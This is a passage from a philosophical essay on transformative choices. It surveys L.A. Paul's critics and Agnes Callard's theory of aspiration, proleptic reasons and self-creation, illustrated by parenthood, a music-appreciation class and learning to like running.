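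McQueen gives revelation a minor role in transformative choices. Paul allows that people can have other reasons for such a choice, and McQueen thinks curiosity might reasonably break a tie between them. The main reasons should come from a person's "practical identity", meaning the values, roles and commitments she endorses. On this view, Julia has good reason to go to Syria because she is a doctor and cares about people in need, whatever it would be like to work there. McQueen answers the objection that Syria may change her values by saying that this need not matter to someone who wants to act with integrity now. Julia therefore judges by her present ends, and McQueen's reply will satisfy only those who already think she should.

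### Younger brothers and supertasters

Several critics argue that a childless person can know something about what it is like to be a parent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has at least some evidence of this. Meena Krishnamurthy argues that similar experiences can give us this knowledge, and babysitting or even raising a cat has something in common with raising a child.

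Paul answers that looking after other people's children may teach you how to change a nappy, but not what it is like to create and raise a child of your own. People who dislike children in general often love their own. According to the encyclopedia, she replies to Harman that Harman may already have had an experience close enough to parenthood that becoming a parent was not epistemically transformative for her. This reply preserves the definition, but the argument then applies only to people whose earlier lives have not prepared them for parenthood, rather than to everyone deciding whether to have a first child. Many people will find it hard to say whether their earlier lives have prepared them.

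Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, grants Paul that nobody can know beforehand what having a child is like, and that what it is like matters more to the decision than anything else. He argues that a prospective parent then needs to predict only whether the experience will be good or bad for her. What an experience is like for someone depends on its other features and on her own traits, and she can know about both. For example, "supertasters" have unusually many and sensitive taste buds and are less likely to enjoy strong flavours. Someone who knows she is a supertaster and that Vegemite is very salty can reasonably expect, before trying it, that she will dislike it.

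But a woman whose childless life is also good needs to know which life would be better, not only that parenthood would be good. She could predict the difference between the two lives, but that takes more evidence, and Paul doubts that anyone has it. In 2015, psychologists had only begun to work out which traits make people happier as parents, so Paul sees no rational basis for a person to be confident that she knows whether she would be one of them. This objection rests on the state of research at the time, and further research might answer it.

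Sharadin also thinks people can often predict how an experience will change them. Adopting a puppy may make a selfish man less selfish, but it won't make him a saint. Sharadin says that once a prospective parent has a reasonable idea of who she will be, she can ask whether parenthood would be good for that person. But this assumes she should use the preferences in the bottom row of the table. The child-free woman in Paul's talk has already made the prediction, and she wants to know why it should guide her.

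### The Mystery Closet

In the best-known reply to Paul, Dougherty and colleagues imagine Mary reading a flyer for a fairground attraction called the "Mystery Closet". The experience inside is so rare that almost no customer will have had it before. Thousands of people have gone in, all say they greatly valued it, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what the experience is like, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it, so it would be rational for her to go in.

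So a person can know roughly how valuable an experience would be for her without knowing what it is like, and step 5 does not follow from step 4. The same is true of bad experiences. Most of us do not know what extreme torture is like, but we would be rational to refuse to undergo it for two dollars. We can also learn how good an experience is by watching others have it. Nobody knows what it is like to be a dog chasing a seagull along a beach, but anyone can see that the dog is having a good time.

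Mary can also use mixed reports. Suppose half of the people who try durian quite like it and the other half find it slightly nauseating. If Mary values these outcomes at 6 and −2, the expected value of ordering durian is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2. If pineapple is worth 5 to her, she should order pineapple.

Dougherty and colleagues think Paul's examples persuade us because they involve two kinds of ignorance. Mary does not know what it is like to see red, and she does not know whether the experience will be pleasant or frightening. People face the second kind of ignorance all the time, and decision theory exists to deal with it. A man may not know whether he will walk home wet or dry, for example, though he knows what each is like.

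They also argue that Paul's reasoning would rule out far too many choices. A first date has a small chance of eventually leading to parenthood, so Mary would need to assign a value to parenthood before she could rationally accept one. Paul has since concentrated on high-stakes decisions. In correspondence with Dougherty and colleagues, she agreed that it can be rational to rely on testimony in the Mystery Closet and simple durian cases. She maintains that real transformative experiences are harder cases because people differ so widely in how much they value them.

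Paul has another answer, based on preferences. In *Reply to Symposiasts* she asks us to suppose that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy seems happy afterwards, and that experts predict we would be happy too. That is not a good reason to have one. Mary should therefore ask how the closet pleases its customers. If it gives them something they would have enjoyed anyway, she should go in. If it alters their brains so that they approve of whatever happened to them, their unanimous praise should not persuade her, and being able to imagine her own contentment in detail would give her no better reason to go in. The lobotomy case therefore supports the claim that a person's later approval may not be a reason for her now, rather than the claim that we need to know what an experience is like.

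### Moss on whether the statistics are about you

The philosopher Sarah Moss, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, makes a more precise point related to Paul's remark that people differ widely. Moss thinks people can know probabilities. If half of the women who give birth call it miraculous, a pregnant woman may be able to know that she has a 50 per cent chance of finding it miraculous. But she does not know this unless she can rule out belonging to a group with a different percentage.

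Suppose 100 out of 200 women call childbirth miraculous. Forty of the 200 declined an epidural, the injection that numbs the lower body, and only four of them call childbirth miraculous, compared with 96 (60 per cent) of the 160 who had the injection. On this evidence, a woman who is going to decline the epidural has a 10 per cent chance of calling childbirth miraculous. A woman who has not decided cannot be sure that the overall figure of 50 per cent applies to her.

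A woman deciding whether to have an epidural could improve her estimate. A prospective parent has a harder task, because she may not know which traits matter or whether she has them. For example, people who need a lot of solitude may find parenthood much worse than others do, and she may never have lived with anyone long enough to learn how much she needs.

Moss's argument is about knowledge, however, and expected utility theory requires only reasonable degrees of belief. Someone who cannot know that her chance is 50 per cent may still have no better estimate, and people act on such estimates when they book a holiday or take a new medicine. The argument gives her a reason to be less confident in the figures, and perhaps to look for women more like herself, but she can still use her estimate in the calculation.

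### Imagining more and imagining better

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amy Kind denies that there is a sharp line between experiences we can imagine and those we cannot. Someone who has never looked after a baby can probably imagine babysitting, and with enough skill she could gradually build from there to imagining being a parent. This is harder, and some people will do it better than others, but Kind thinks it is possible in principle.

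Nomy Arpaly attributes much of what looks like a special kind of ignorance to poor imagination. Sometimes an important detail never occurs to us, just as most people have not considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached its stomach. Sometimes we trust our imaginations too much, as when relatives of a depressed person do not believe her because they think they can picture how she feels. Experience would correct both mistakes, but so might a well-chosen question or a willingness to listen.

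In reply to a similar suggestion from the philosopher Jenann Ismael, Paul agrees that people can train their imaginations and that novels and films help them sympathize with others, but she thinks an "epistemic wall" remains. If you tell a veteran that you know what it was like to fight in Vietnam because you have seen a graphic film about it, he will think you are missing something, and Paul expects that you will sense it too.

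The veteran would be right, but a young man deciding whether to enlist does not need to know everything the veteran knows. If the film has given him a rough idea of how frightened he would be, that may be enough. The difficulty Paul describes is much greater in other cases. A person born deaf has no similar experience from which to form an idea of hearing, and the same goes for Mary and colour. Parenthood seems to fall between these cases, so it is a weaker central example than Paul needs. Whether people actually predict such experiences badly is an empirical question.

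### Choosing without knowing what it is like

In *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017), a critical notice of Paul's book, Krister Bykvist and H. Orri Stefánsson question whether what an experience is like should matter so much. They call someone a "texture fetishist" if the value she places on an outcome depends very largely on how it feels to experience it. Villiger counts Bykvist and Stefánsson among the philosophers who think that people can often choose rationally by considering other things they value.

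Suppose a woman gives raising a child a value of 40, whatever it feels like, because family matters to her. The best childless life open to her is worth 15. If she is confident that the experience itself would take away no more than 20, she should have the child, since even at worst it would be worth 40 − 20 = 20, still more than 15. She can therefore choose rationally without knowing what parenthood is like, as long as she can set a limit on how bad it might be.

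In the 2015 article, Paul says that a prospective parent has no reasonable way to narrow the range of values or their probabilities. This is believable about becoming a vampire, but harder to believe about parenthood, because so many parents have described both the worst and the best of it.

Paul also rejects the charge of fetishism. She agrees that moral and other objective values count, but says they do not settle the choices she has in mind. The blind man agonizes because he must give up one way of living for another, and he wants to know what he would lose and gain. Paul also thinks that people learn much else through their feelings. Until a woman has felt attached to her own child, she cannot know how she will respond when the child interrupts an important piece of work. Paul is surely right that caring about such things isn't shallow. But even if a person cares about them a great deal,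 it need not be irrational for her to choose without knowing them.

### If the unknown becomes known

After ten years of replies to Paul, philosophers still have no satisfactory definition of an authentic decision. Even when they accept Paul's assumptions, they disagree about whether anyone can make a transformative choice rationally. Villiger finds that critics have probably objected most to the requirement that people simulate an outcome in their own minds. Villiger thinks someone can choose both rationally and authentically by reflecting on her past and present desires and consulting other people's testimony.

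Psychologists also study transformative experience. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists as open questions whether the new knowledge must come before the personal change, and whether either happens suddenly or gradually. It also mentions that people may lose knowledge when they change, and no longer know what experiences used to be like for them. If so, a parent who says she would never go back to life without children may not remember very well what that life was like.

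Bykvist wants to treat not knowing what an experience will be like and being changed by it as separate problems. Paul refuses because she thinks that in life-defining cases the new knowledge causes the change. That may be how such changes usually happen, but people can face a conflict between their present and future preferences even when they know what the experience will be like. Examples are Ullmann-Margalit's man who feared becoming boring and the child-free woman in Paul's own talk.

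Suppose a woman brought up her baby brother because their mother was ill. For six years she put him first, gave up most of her friends and did not mind. She is now thirty, her brother lives with an aunt, and she has come to value her independence more than anything. She knows what it is like to care for a small child, and she expects that with a child of her own she would again stop minding what she gave up. Paul would probably say that parenthood can no longer be epistemically transformative for her. Revelation cannot help her decide, because she has little left to discover, and other parents would only tell her what she already believes.

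She still has two rankings. By her present values she should remain childless, and by the values she expects to acquire she should have a child. She might give some weight to each, as Pettigrew proposes. If she judges only by her present ends, as in the fixed-goal model, she has a clear answer and should remain childless.

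## Argument from cases: Callard on reasons for learning to value something

Callard thinks people come to care about new things by working at it, often for years, and finding out what the new thing is worth as they go. She thinks they seldom do it by choosing between how they rank their options now and how they would rank them later. Someone who knows both rankings may still be unable to choose between them.

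Callard's main example is of two students in a music appreciation class, whom Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls Brad and Jane. Both want a good grade, and Brad does not mind if he never sees the point of music. Jane also wants to come to love music, and she would turn down any method of getting the grade that did not help her do so. If a friend offered them model answers that guaranteed top marks without any listening, Brad should take them and Jane should refuse. If Brad finished the class devoted to Schubert but with a poor grade, he would have failed at what he set out to do. With the same result, Jane could be annoyed about the grade and still think the term a success.

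Jane does not love music yet. She has to make herself sit through symphonies, promises herself chocolate if she listens a little longer, and daydreams about walking into a concert hall as someone who appreciates the music. A person who already valued music would not need these tricks. Jane also cannot explain to her own satisfaction what she expects to get out of the class.

Jane may already believe that music is valuable, as Callard believes that opera is, without yet valuing it. Following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, Callard says that to value something is to believe it is good, to be emotionally sensitive to it, to see it as giving one reasons to act, and to feel that these responses are warranted. Jane is still working on the last three. Callard's mother values opera, so it would make sense for her to spend a lot of money on a trip to Bayreuth. If Callard made the same trip, people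 who know her would be mystified, because opera does not matter much to her.

### Self-cultivation, ambition and aspiration

Callard calls what Jane is doing aspiration, which she defines as "the rational process by which we work to care about" something new. Self-cultivation, by contrast, is changing oneself to serve values one already holds. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration* on whether people can create their own values, Callard (2018) gives the example of a person who joins a gym for her health and expects to acquire an inclination to exercise.

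Callard cultivated herself in this sense when she gave up vegetarianism. She was visiting relatives in Hungary, who put meat in everything they cooked for her, and she decided that a good guest would eat it and enjoy it, so she set about learning to like meat. She valued hospitality throughout and changed her tastes to fit that value.

Her attempt to become a classicist went differently. As a college senior, she could have said only that she hoped for "a fulfilling life". In graduate school she fought through thousands of pages of translation, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus and Plato, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She was trying to see what was good about classics, not to serve some other value of hers, and in her better moments she began to see it.

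In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard uses "ambition" only for making a large change whose value one fully grasps in advance. A woman is ambitious if she wants to be president and knows exactly what she would get out of it. If she wins and looks back on her campaign, she will find that her past self wanted the same things for the same reasons. Her ambition could turn into aspiration if she discovered that she had a lot to learn about what the job was for.

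The outcome does not show which of these a person was doing. The gym-goer may come to love exercise for its own sake, and a student who chose medicine for the steady income may come to care about her patients. Both would then have a new final end that they had not been working toward. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, describes someone who gets up early to exercise because she has no other time, notices that she has more energy, and eventually realizes she has become a morning person. Thomason suspects that many changes in what people value happen like this, and that philosophers, who tend to plan their lives, overestimate how many people aspire.

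### What Jane's reason could be

Callard thinks Jane must be acting for a reason, because she is doing the work herself rather than simply being shaped by her surroundings. But it is hard to say what the reason is. It can't just be the grade, or Jane would take the model answers, and it can't be the love of music, because she doesn't love it enough. In a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, excerpted in Leiter Reports (2018), Callard imagines a student explaining that classical music is one of the great goods of civilization. The student's words would be "a little bit hollow", and she could not say much if asked to go on.

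Combining the two reasons also fails to explain why someone would take a class to learn to appreciate music. A person who wanted a good grade and also loved music for its own sake would already appreciate it, so it would be strange for them to sign up to learn how.

Callard argues that liking music a little is not enough to give Jane her reason for taking the class. A desire explains why someone tries to satisfy it, but not why she tries to make it stronger. If I faintly want to hear a symphony, I have a reason to hear one, but no reason yet to want symphonies more than I do. Callard compares two women, Anne and Sue, who enjoy music to exactly the same degree. Sue is satisfied with this, while Anne wants to appreciate music more and has a reason to take the class. Since they enjoy music equally, their enjoyment can't be what gives Anne a reason that Sue lacks.

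We could then say that Anne has a second-order desire to desire music more. Callard accepts this but asks what reason Anne has for that desire, and thinks the answer is again the value of music, which Anne is badly placed to appreciate. Callard also considers curiosity, arguing that people can be curious only about what they think there is to learn, and that a good education changes their idea of what that is. First-year students do not arrive with a physicist's questions, because learning to ask them is part of learning physics.

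After rejecting these candidates, Callard (2016) introduces a new kind of reason in *Proleptic Reasons*. "Proleptic" comes from a Greek word for anticipation. She tells Marshall that a proleptic reason is an "acknowledgedly defective variant of a more standard reason". Callard insists that it is a single reason with two faces. The proximate face is whatever appeals to Jane as she is now, such as the grade or the thought of being cultured. The distal face is the value of music as she will see it if she succeeds. The grade motivates Jane to listen tonight, but she is embarrassed that it matters to her and is trying to become someone who doesn't need it.

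Hartman, in the review *Aspiration*, explains how this conflicts with decision theory. A student he calls Gina could take music appreciation or another psychology course, which would satisfy her present desires much better. She takes music, so decision theory counts her as irrational. Callard replies that when people in some area of life typically fail to meet a standard, we should consider whether the standard is wrong. This is a weak reason to reconsider it, since gamblers typically expect red after a long run of black, and we don't revise probability theory to suit them. Callard also needs to claim that Gina's choice, unlike the gambler's expectation, still seems sensible on reflection, which most readers would probably grant.

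### Must a reason start from what a person already wants?

Bernard Williams argued that all reasons are internal, meaning that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from motivations she already has. His example is Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insist that he must join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If sound deliberation could not lead him from anything he cares about to enlisting, then on Williams's view he has no reason to enlist.

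Williams had a broad idea of deliberation, which includes working out what would make for an entertaining evening and using one's imagination to discover new wants. Callard thinks it is still too narrow to cover Jane's case. Jane can't reason or imagine her way from good grades and a mild interest to the full value of music, because she doesn't yet have the capacities needed to imagine it. So proleptic reasons are not internal, and if Jane has one, Williams was wrong to claim that all reasons are internal.

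An internalist can answer that Jane needs only a route to taking the class, and Wolfson finds a short one. Anne, unlike Sue, is dissatisfied with how little she wants music. This dissatisfaction is a present motivation of a kind Williams would accept, and it explains why Anne enrols and Sue doesn't.

Callard describes the dissatisfaction as an attempt to acquire a desire, not as just another desire. Treating it as a fact about what Jane wants today would be like describing a flying arrow by listing its positions, which on Aristotle's view leaves out its motion. But an internalist will want to know what moved Jane to make the attempt. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard allows that earlier desires and thoughts may cause the whole process in the ordinary way. She claims, however, that the values of the person Jane is trying to become set the standard for whether those early desires were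 on the right track.

Jane might think in September that loving music means being swept away by big tunes. By June she may find that she loves following how a composer takes a small tune apart, and say that this was what she was after all along. Her later understanding corrects her earlier desire, and a theory that starts only from what she wanted in September has to explain how. An internalist could say that she wanted whatever music lovers get from music and has found out what it is. That description seems fair, but it also makes the content of her desire depend on something she did not yet understand, which is much of what Callard meant by the distal face.

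### The decision to have a child

Callard's objection that opting compresses a long process into a single moment applies to Paul as well as to Ullmann-Margalit. The Philosophers' Magazine review *Aspiration* notes that both keep the idea that a person decides to be changed and the change then unfolds by itself. Paul's suggestion of choosing in order to discover a new life follows this pattern.

On Callard's view, a couple who decide to have a child have usually been moving toward parenthood for some time. They imagine and fantasize about it, try to learn about it, and watch other people's children with their own future in mind. Thomason reports that Callard recognizes a "let's go for it" moment but places it within this longer process. By then, the woman's future preferences are no longer entirely foreign to her, though they are not yet fully hers.

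Callard also uses the case of a woman who wants a child and cannot have one. As Callard reads Paul, this woman's grief would be irrational because she does not know what she is missing. Callard thinks the grief is rational and, Hartman reports, treats this as evidence that aspiration is rational too. Callard presumably reasons that if a person could not value parenthood before having a child, the woman would have lost nothing she could value, so if her grief makes sense, she must already be some way toward having a parent's values.

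The example is persuasive against the idea that prospective parents choose blindly. But a critic like Wolfson could accept it, because a woman who grieves for a child has a strong desire for one now, and an ordinary desire is enough to explain why she tried to have one.

Callard's account is also less useful for people who are not already aspiring. Ullmann-Margalit's man who feared becoming boring was not trying to see what was good about his friends' lives, and Wolfson observes that a change like his seems to happen to a person. Many parents, Wolfson adds, say they were transformed the instant they met their newborn, which is hard to describe as a rational process. The happily child-free woman in Paul's talk does not aspire to be a mother, so she has no proleptic reason to become one. That may be the right conclusion for her, but Callard says that other people and circumstances start an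 aspiration before the aspirant has any control over it, so her theory can't help anyone decide whether to begin.

### Katsafanas learns to like running

Katsafanas agrees that people deliberately acquire new values, but doubts that we need a new kind of reason to explain it. In his own example, he used to detest running and wanted to stop at every moment of a run. But he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge, and he set out to make himself enjoy the running too. As he got fitter, it became almost effortless. He also began to enjoy things he had not noticed before, such as holding to his course through pain and controlling his fatigue. Eventually he loved running for its own sake.

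He objects that Callard's argument about weak desires works only if we look at one desire in isolation. His mild desire to run could not explain why he tried to strengthen it, but many of his other desires could. We can illustrate this by scoring the attractions and drawbacks of a run at two different times.

| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Clear head, fresh air and a challenge | 5 | 5 |
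| Unpleasantness | −4 | 0 |
| Control over his own fatigue | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 1 | 8 |

The total is above zero in both columns, so it made sense for him to run both in the first month and a year later. His reasons changed over the year, but he never needed a single reason that appealed both to what he already valued and to what he was still learning to value.

These figures explain why he went running, but not why he tried to love it. Suppose that cycling would have given him the same clear head, fresh air and challenge without the unpleasantness, and so would have scored 5 from the first day. In the first month he had not yet discovered the pleasure of controlling his fatigue, so as far as he could tell, running could at best become as good as cycling. If he wanted only the things in the top row, he should have taken up cycling instead. If he learned to enjoy running merely to make those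 things easier to get, he was cultivating himself like the gym-goer. But if he would have kept running anyway, because he suspected that running had something of its own to offer, he was aspiring in Callard's sense. Katsafanas could reply that this suspicion is one more ordinary reason and add a row for it.

Katsafanas also objects to how Callard counts reasons. Becoming a doctor takes years and consists of thousands of smaller actions. A medical student's wish to be a doctor doesn't fully explain why she is giving a particular patient a particular injection, and Katsafanas sees no point in looking for a single reason behind all those years. It is also not unusual for two considerations to combine into something more than their sum. A good athlete wants both a challenge and a win. He could get a challenge by tying his shoes together or a win by playing against children, but he wants opponents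 who are hard to beat without being unbeatable. Nobody thinks we need a special theory of reasons to explain this.

Katsafanas seems right that Jane's reasons not simply adding up is no evidence for a new kind of reason. But unlike the athlete, who understands both of the things he wants and is not trying to give up either, Jane is trying to stop caring about the grade and does not yet understand what is supposed to replace it. Callard's case therefore depends on what Jane fails to understand, which is the target of Katsafanas's last objection.

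People often act intentionally and for reasons with a poor grasp of what they are doing. Someone arguing with a friend about who was at fault may not notice his own jealousy, and a man who campaigns against immigration may not see how much his economic fears drive him. Jane can say that music seems valuable to her, that she cannot yet explain why, and that she is trying to find out. She can also point to people she respects who love music. Katsafanas notes that Callard's aspirants always seem to have such people to copy, and that Callard never discusses anyone who aspires to value something nobody else values.

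Katsafanas's review was published in 2021 in a journal symposium on the book. Callard contributed a *Response to Critics*, according to her University of Chicago (2025) publication list. Her earlier writings suggest a reply to this last objection. Jane knows that her account of herself is incomplete and is taking the class to help complete it, whereas the jealous friend doesn't know that his is incomplete and isn't arguing in order to complete it.

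Katsafanas would say that "I want to find out why people love music" is a good reason, and that Jane fully understands it. But finding out would not be enough for her. A psychologist could satisfy her curiosity by discovering exactly what listeners get from a Beethoven quartet, yet still find quartets boring. If Jane ended up in that position, she would have failed. So if Jane's reason is an ordinary one, it has to be the wish to love music herself, which again raises the question of what she sees in music that makes her want that.

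### Wolfson on wanting what one half understands

Wolfson answers that Jane sees some of what is good about music. Jane may once have heard a piece that absorbed her, or one that both baffled and intrigued her, as modern free improvisation did Wolfson. She may have read a critic who had heard more in a performance than she did. She can then explain herself by saying that music interests her, that she has been curious ever since that concert, or that other people are getting more out of music than she is. These are a learner's reasons, but she has them now, and they are enough to move her. When the homework bores her, she can remind herself why she signed up.

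In Plato's *Symposium*, a dialogue on love that Callard also discusses, the priestess Diotima teaches Socrates that lovers of wisdom are neither wise nor ignorant. Wolfson thinks Callard's account cannot accommodate this condition. Callard says that an aspirant partially grasps a value, but she explains this partial grasp as a reason the aspirant has now, such as the grade, and another that she doesn't have yet. Wolfson finds the resulting student hard to recognize. Jane bribes herself with chocolate, watches her own progress and hardly seems to like music, whereas people who are falling in love don't have to stifle yawns and force themselves to pay attention.

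If Jane is like that, Wolfson suggests the less flattering explanation that she believes people ought to appreciate music, feels guilty that she doesn't, and takes the class to live up to her idea of herself. We can test this by asking whether she would accept a substitute for learning to appreciate music. A student who wanted only to stop feeling guilty should cancel the class if a therapist could rid her of the guilt in an afternoon. A vain student would not cancel, because she wants to deserve her good opinion of herself, but she would be just as happy with another accomplishment that people admired as much. Jane, as Callard describes her, would accept neither substitute.

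Callard also answers the friendlier version. She tells Marshall that nobody can try to acquire a new desire without an old one that points in roughly the right direction, but she denies that the new desire must be a means of satisfying the old one. In another of Plato's dialogues, Socrates tells the young politician Alcibiades that his wish to rule the world is really a wish for wisdom and virtue. If Alcibiades came to agree, he would pursue them because he had learned that they were what he wanted, not as another route to power. In her 2017 essay on liberal education, Callard compares an aspirant's early appreciation of a value to "the spongy mud of a swamp", which gives some footing, though less firm than the self-cultivator's.

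Callard recognizes that a stubborn critic will say that a person's initial grounds for pursuing a value are either sufficient or not, so she turns to students who arrive at college with no particular value in mind. Many of her own students had not even heard of philosophy, and she herself began in physics and came to classics through it. Such students have no early acquaintance with the value they end up with, but she thinks it would distort what they are doing to say that their teachers simply change them, or that they are shopping for something they already want.

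This example is less decisive than Callard hopes. A student who has never heard of philosophy is not yet aspiring to value it. She might go to a lecture because it fits her timetable, keep thinking about an argument she heard there, and return the following week. Before the lecture she had only a general wish for an education, and after it she has the kind of partial acquaintance that Wolfson describes. Callard could reply that the general wish was already guiding her, since it made her the sort of student who would return. That may be so, but the wish seems like an ordinary desire to learn.

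Judging by these cases, Wolfson and Katsafanas have the stronger argument about whether we need a new category of reasons, but Callard is more convincing about what people do. Neither critic denies that Jane gains a new final end, or that she does so partly by thinking and working. If Wolfson is right, Jane's ends change, partly through her reasoning, yet she can judge each step by what she cares about when she takes it. Her case would then count against two of the ideas behind the word "fixed", that ends stay constant and that reasoning can't change them, but leave the third, that present ends are the standard, largely intact. Whether a model with a single unchanging goal could produce the same behaviour is a separate question.

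### Aspiring to the wrong things

In *Against Aspiration*, a 2023 post on her newsletter, the philosopher Kate Manne calls the whole idea of aspiration "unbearably middle class". She thinks people who aspire are often trying to move up according to "bankrupt moral values", for example by getting a thinner body or a fancier degree. She points out that Callard's examples include learning to enjoy classical art and becoming a doctor, and says such practices are built on exclusion. *Enough Is Enough*, a hostile response in The Point, quotes much of her argument.

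The Point answers the complaint about class by saying that working-class people may also want to discover art or help save lives, and that suggesting otherwise is condescending. Callard concedes part of the complaint in her essay on liberal education, where she says that the freedom to explore for years without having to produce anything useful goes with many forms of privilege. That affects who gets the chance to aspire to such things, but it doesn't show anything wrong with loving music.

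The complaint about harm is more serious, but Callard's theory has an answer to it. On her view, nobody can become bad by aspiring, because aspiration is a way of learning what is valuable, and a person cannot learn what isn't true. Someone who works hard at becoming a gangster wants money and power, which he already understands, so he is merely ambitious. By the same reasoning, a woman who starves herself to be thin is not aspiring if thinness is not worth having.

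Wolfson thinks this moralizes the theory needlessly, since we could describe how someone comes to live by the gangsters' code of silence without approving of it. Thomason also wants a broader idea of what counts as good. Her example is the rock band Motörhead, whose singer said they would be the dirtiest rock and roll band in the world. By turning up their amplifiers and practising playing faster, they could gradually get better at something whose value most people would struggle to see.

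Callard's restriction doesn't help the dieter either. She has models to imitate, feels dissatisfied with herself as she is, can't quite say what will be so good about being thin, and makes herself go on when she would rather stop. Her experience is very like Jane's. Thomason makes a related point about a woman trying to like yoga. Callard distinguishes trying to enjoy something from pretending to enjoy it, but the woman may not be able to tell whether she is starting to feel relaxed or only telling herself that she is, especially when everyone around her thinks she ought to like yoga.

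Callard admits that aspirants may not find the value they were seeking. A person who is disappointed at least finds out that something went wrong. But the dieter may succeed, come to love being thin for its own sake, and pity her former self for enjoying dinner. Jane may feel much the same about having preferred chocolate to Schubert. We have to judge for ourselves what music and thinness are worth before we can say that one of them has learned something and the other has not.

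## Can a person be the author of her own new values?

Suppose Jane finishes her music class, keeps listening for years and ends up loving music for its own sake. Most people would say that she brought this about herself. Callard agrees, but first sets out an argument, adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson, that nobody can do this.

If a new value follows from the values a person already has, she has only worked out what she was already committed to and has created nothing new. If it does not follow from them, it must have come to her by accident or through other people's influence, so she did not bring about the change herself.

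Callard tests this on a person who comes to value a means to an end he already values. Suppose a man who wants to stay healthy takes up swimming. He has only found a new way to pursue an old final end. If he used to hate water, getting over that would be a real change. But learning that swimming is good for him can't explain the change by itself, because he could have kept hating water and given up on his health. If he swam because he cared about his health more than he hated water, his old values determined the outcome. If they did not determine it, he changed on a whim.

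Callard grants that working out what one's values imply can take years of effort. But she then asks how the man came to value health, and the dilemma applies again. Going back through his life, we reach selves who were less and less able to create anything, and finally an infant.

Strawson himself was arguing against moral responsibility. He thought nobody can be truly responsible for acting from a character she did not create. *Two Sorts of Self-Creation*, a paper on his argument, observes that it ultimately rests on intuitions about control over oneself and responsibility. Callard tells Marshall that she has nothing to say about responsibility for actions. She wants to show only that people are partly responsible for the kind of people they are.

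### Approving of oneself

Harry Frankfurt contrasts an addict who rejects his craving with one who is glad to have it. Christine Korsgaard would ask whether each man endorses being an addict as part of his identity, and Gary Watson whether the craving agrees with what he judges valuable. Callard describes all three as accounts of self-endorsement, in which a person steps back from some feature of herself and approves or disapproves of it. People can judge their cravings this way, but Callard argues that they can't acquire a value this way, because they have only their existing values to judge by.

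Her example is an agent with exactly three values. Suppose the agent is a woman who values equality, independence and her own appearance. If she asks whether her appearance matters, her answer will depend partly on how much it already matters to her. She can avoid this by asking whether someone who valued only equality and independence should also value her appearance. The answer may be no, but she is not that person, so it does not tell her what to value.

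She could instead ask whether her three values fit together. She may conclude that caring so much about her looks makes her less independent, and that she ought to stop. She then has a new opinion about what she should value, but she will probably go on caring as much about her looks. Callard says beliefs may be different, since someone who concludes that she ought to believe something may thereby believe it, but concluding that she ought to feel something does not even tend to produce the feeling.

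### Making plans for oneself

The woman could act on her new opinion and try to change. Callard reads several philosophers as describing this kind of self-cultivation. Jean Hampton retells a newspaper story about an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager. His parents discouraged him, and he worked in computing and then on Wall Street before he quit to go to clown school. Hampton admires him for resisting social pressure. Callard notices how little the banker had to learn. He already valued clowning as a teenager, and the story leaves out how he came to value it.

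Richard Holton defends sticking to a resolution without reconsidering it. A man who decides at breakfast to give up smoking does well to keep to that decision in the evening, when a craving may distort his judgement, because he was thinking more clearly when he made it. This reason does not apply to Jane, who in her first week of class is not a better judge of music than she will be after years of listening.

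Michael Bratman suggests that when several options are equally good by someone's values, she can settle what she ought to do by committing herself to one. Callard applies this to Sartre's student, who was torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. If he already loved his mother deeply, choosing her developed a value he had, but if he cared little for her, the choice was arbitrary.

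Michael Smith's version is harder to dismiss. He thinks systematic reasoning can create new desires that do not derive from old ones. Imagine a man who cares about the schooling of his own children, his nieces and his neighbours' children. He sees no good reason to stop there, and comes to care about children he will never meet. His old values gave him a reason for the new one but did not entail it, since he could have gone on caring only about children he knew without contradicting himself. The dilemma leaves out this possibility because it rests on the assumption that older values already contain any value that follows rationally from them.

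Callard could answer that the man has so far concluded only that he ought to care. But if he then volunteers at a school across town and comes to care, he will have gained a new final end by becoming a more coherent version of himself, which is how Callard describes self-cultivation. This does not help Jane, since nothing she values implies in the same way that she ought to care about music.

### The later self as the standard

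These accounts all give the earlier self authority over the later one. Joseph Raz even compares taking up a goal to making a promise, which the later self then has reason to keep. Callard instead gives the later self authority over the earlier one. Jane looks up to the music lover she hopes to become, tries to live up to her, and hopes that she would approve. She does not decide what that person should be like.

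Callard restates the dilemma as two requirements. First, the values of the earlier and later selves must be connected, with one set providing the standard for the other, because otherwise the change is random. Second, the later self must have at least one value that does not depend on the earlier self's values, because otherwise none of her values is new. These requirements conflict only if we assume that the earlier self's values provide the standard. Jane can meet both if her early efforts are judged by the values of the person she is trying to become.

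For example, Jane pinches herself to stay awake during a symphony. Taken alone, the pinching shows that she does not appreciate the music. It counts as a response to music only because she is working toward listening without having to pinch herself.

Callard says her claim is about norms, not causes, so it does not imply that a person who does not exist yet is acting on Jane now. Jane's early efforts produce her later love of music, but the standard for judging those efforts comes later. Similarly, a composer may write an opening phrase and build a song from it. The finished song can show that a note in the opening was wrong, though it did not cause him to write that note.

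Callard objects that in rival accounts the earlier self's only claim to authority over new values is that she came first. Her own reversal has the same weakness, since coming last is no better a claim. Callard mentions people fiercely attached to their independence who become wonderful parents, and couples who longed for children and, after infertility, come to embrace life without them. A woman who could work toward either life has two possible later selves, and each might approve of the efforts that led to her. Like Baumann's Simone, she cannot choose between the two lives by consulting those later selves.

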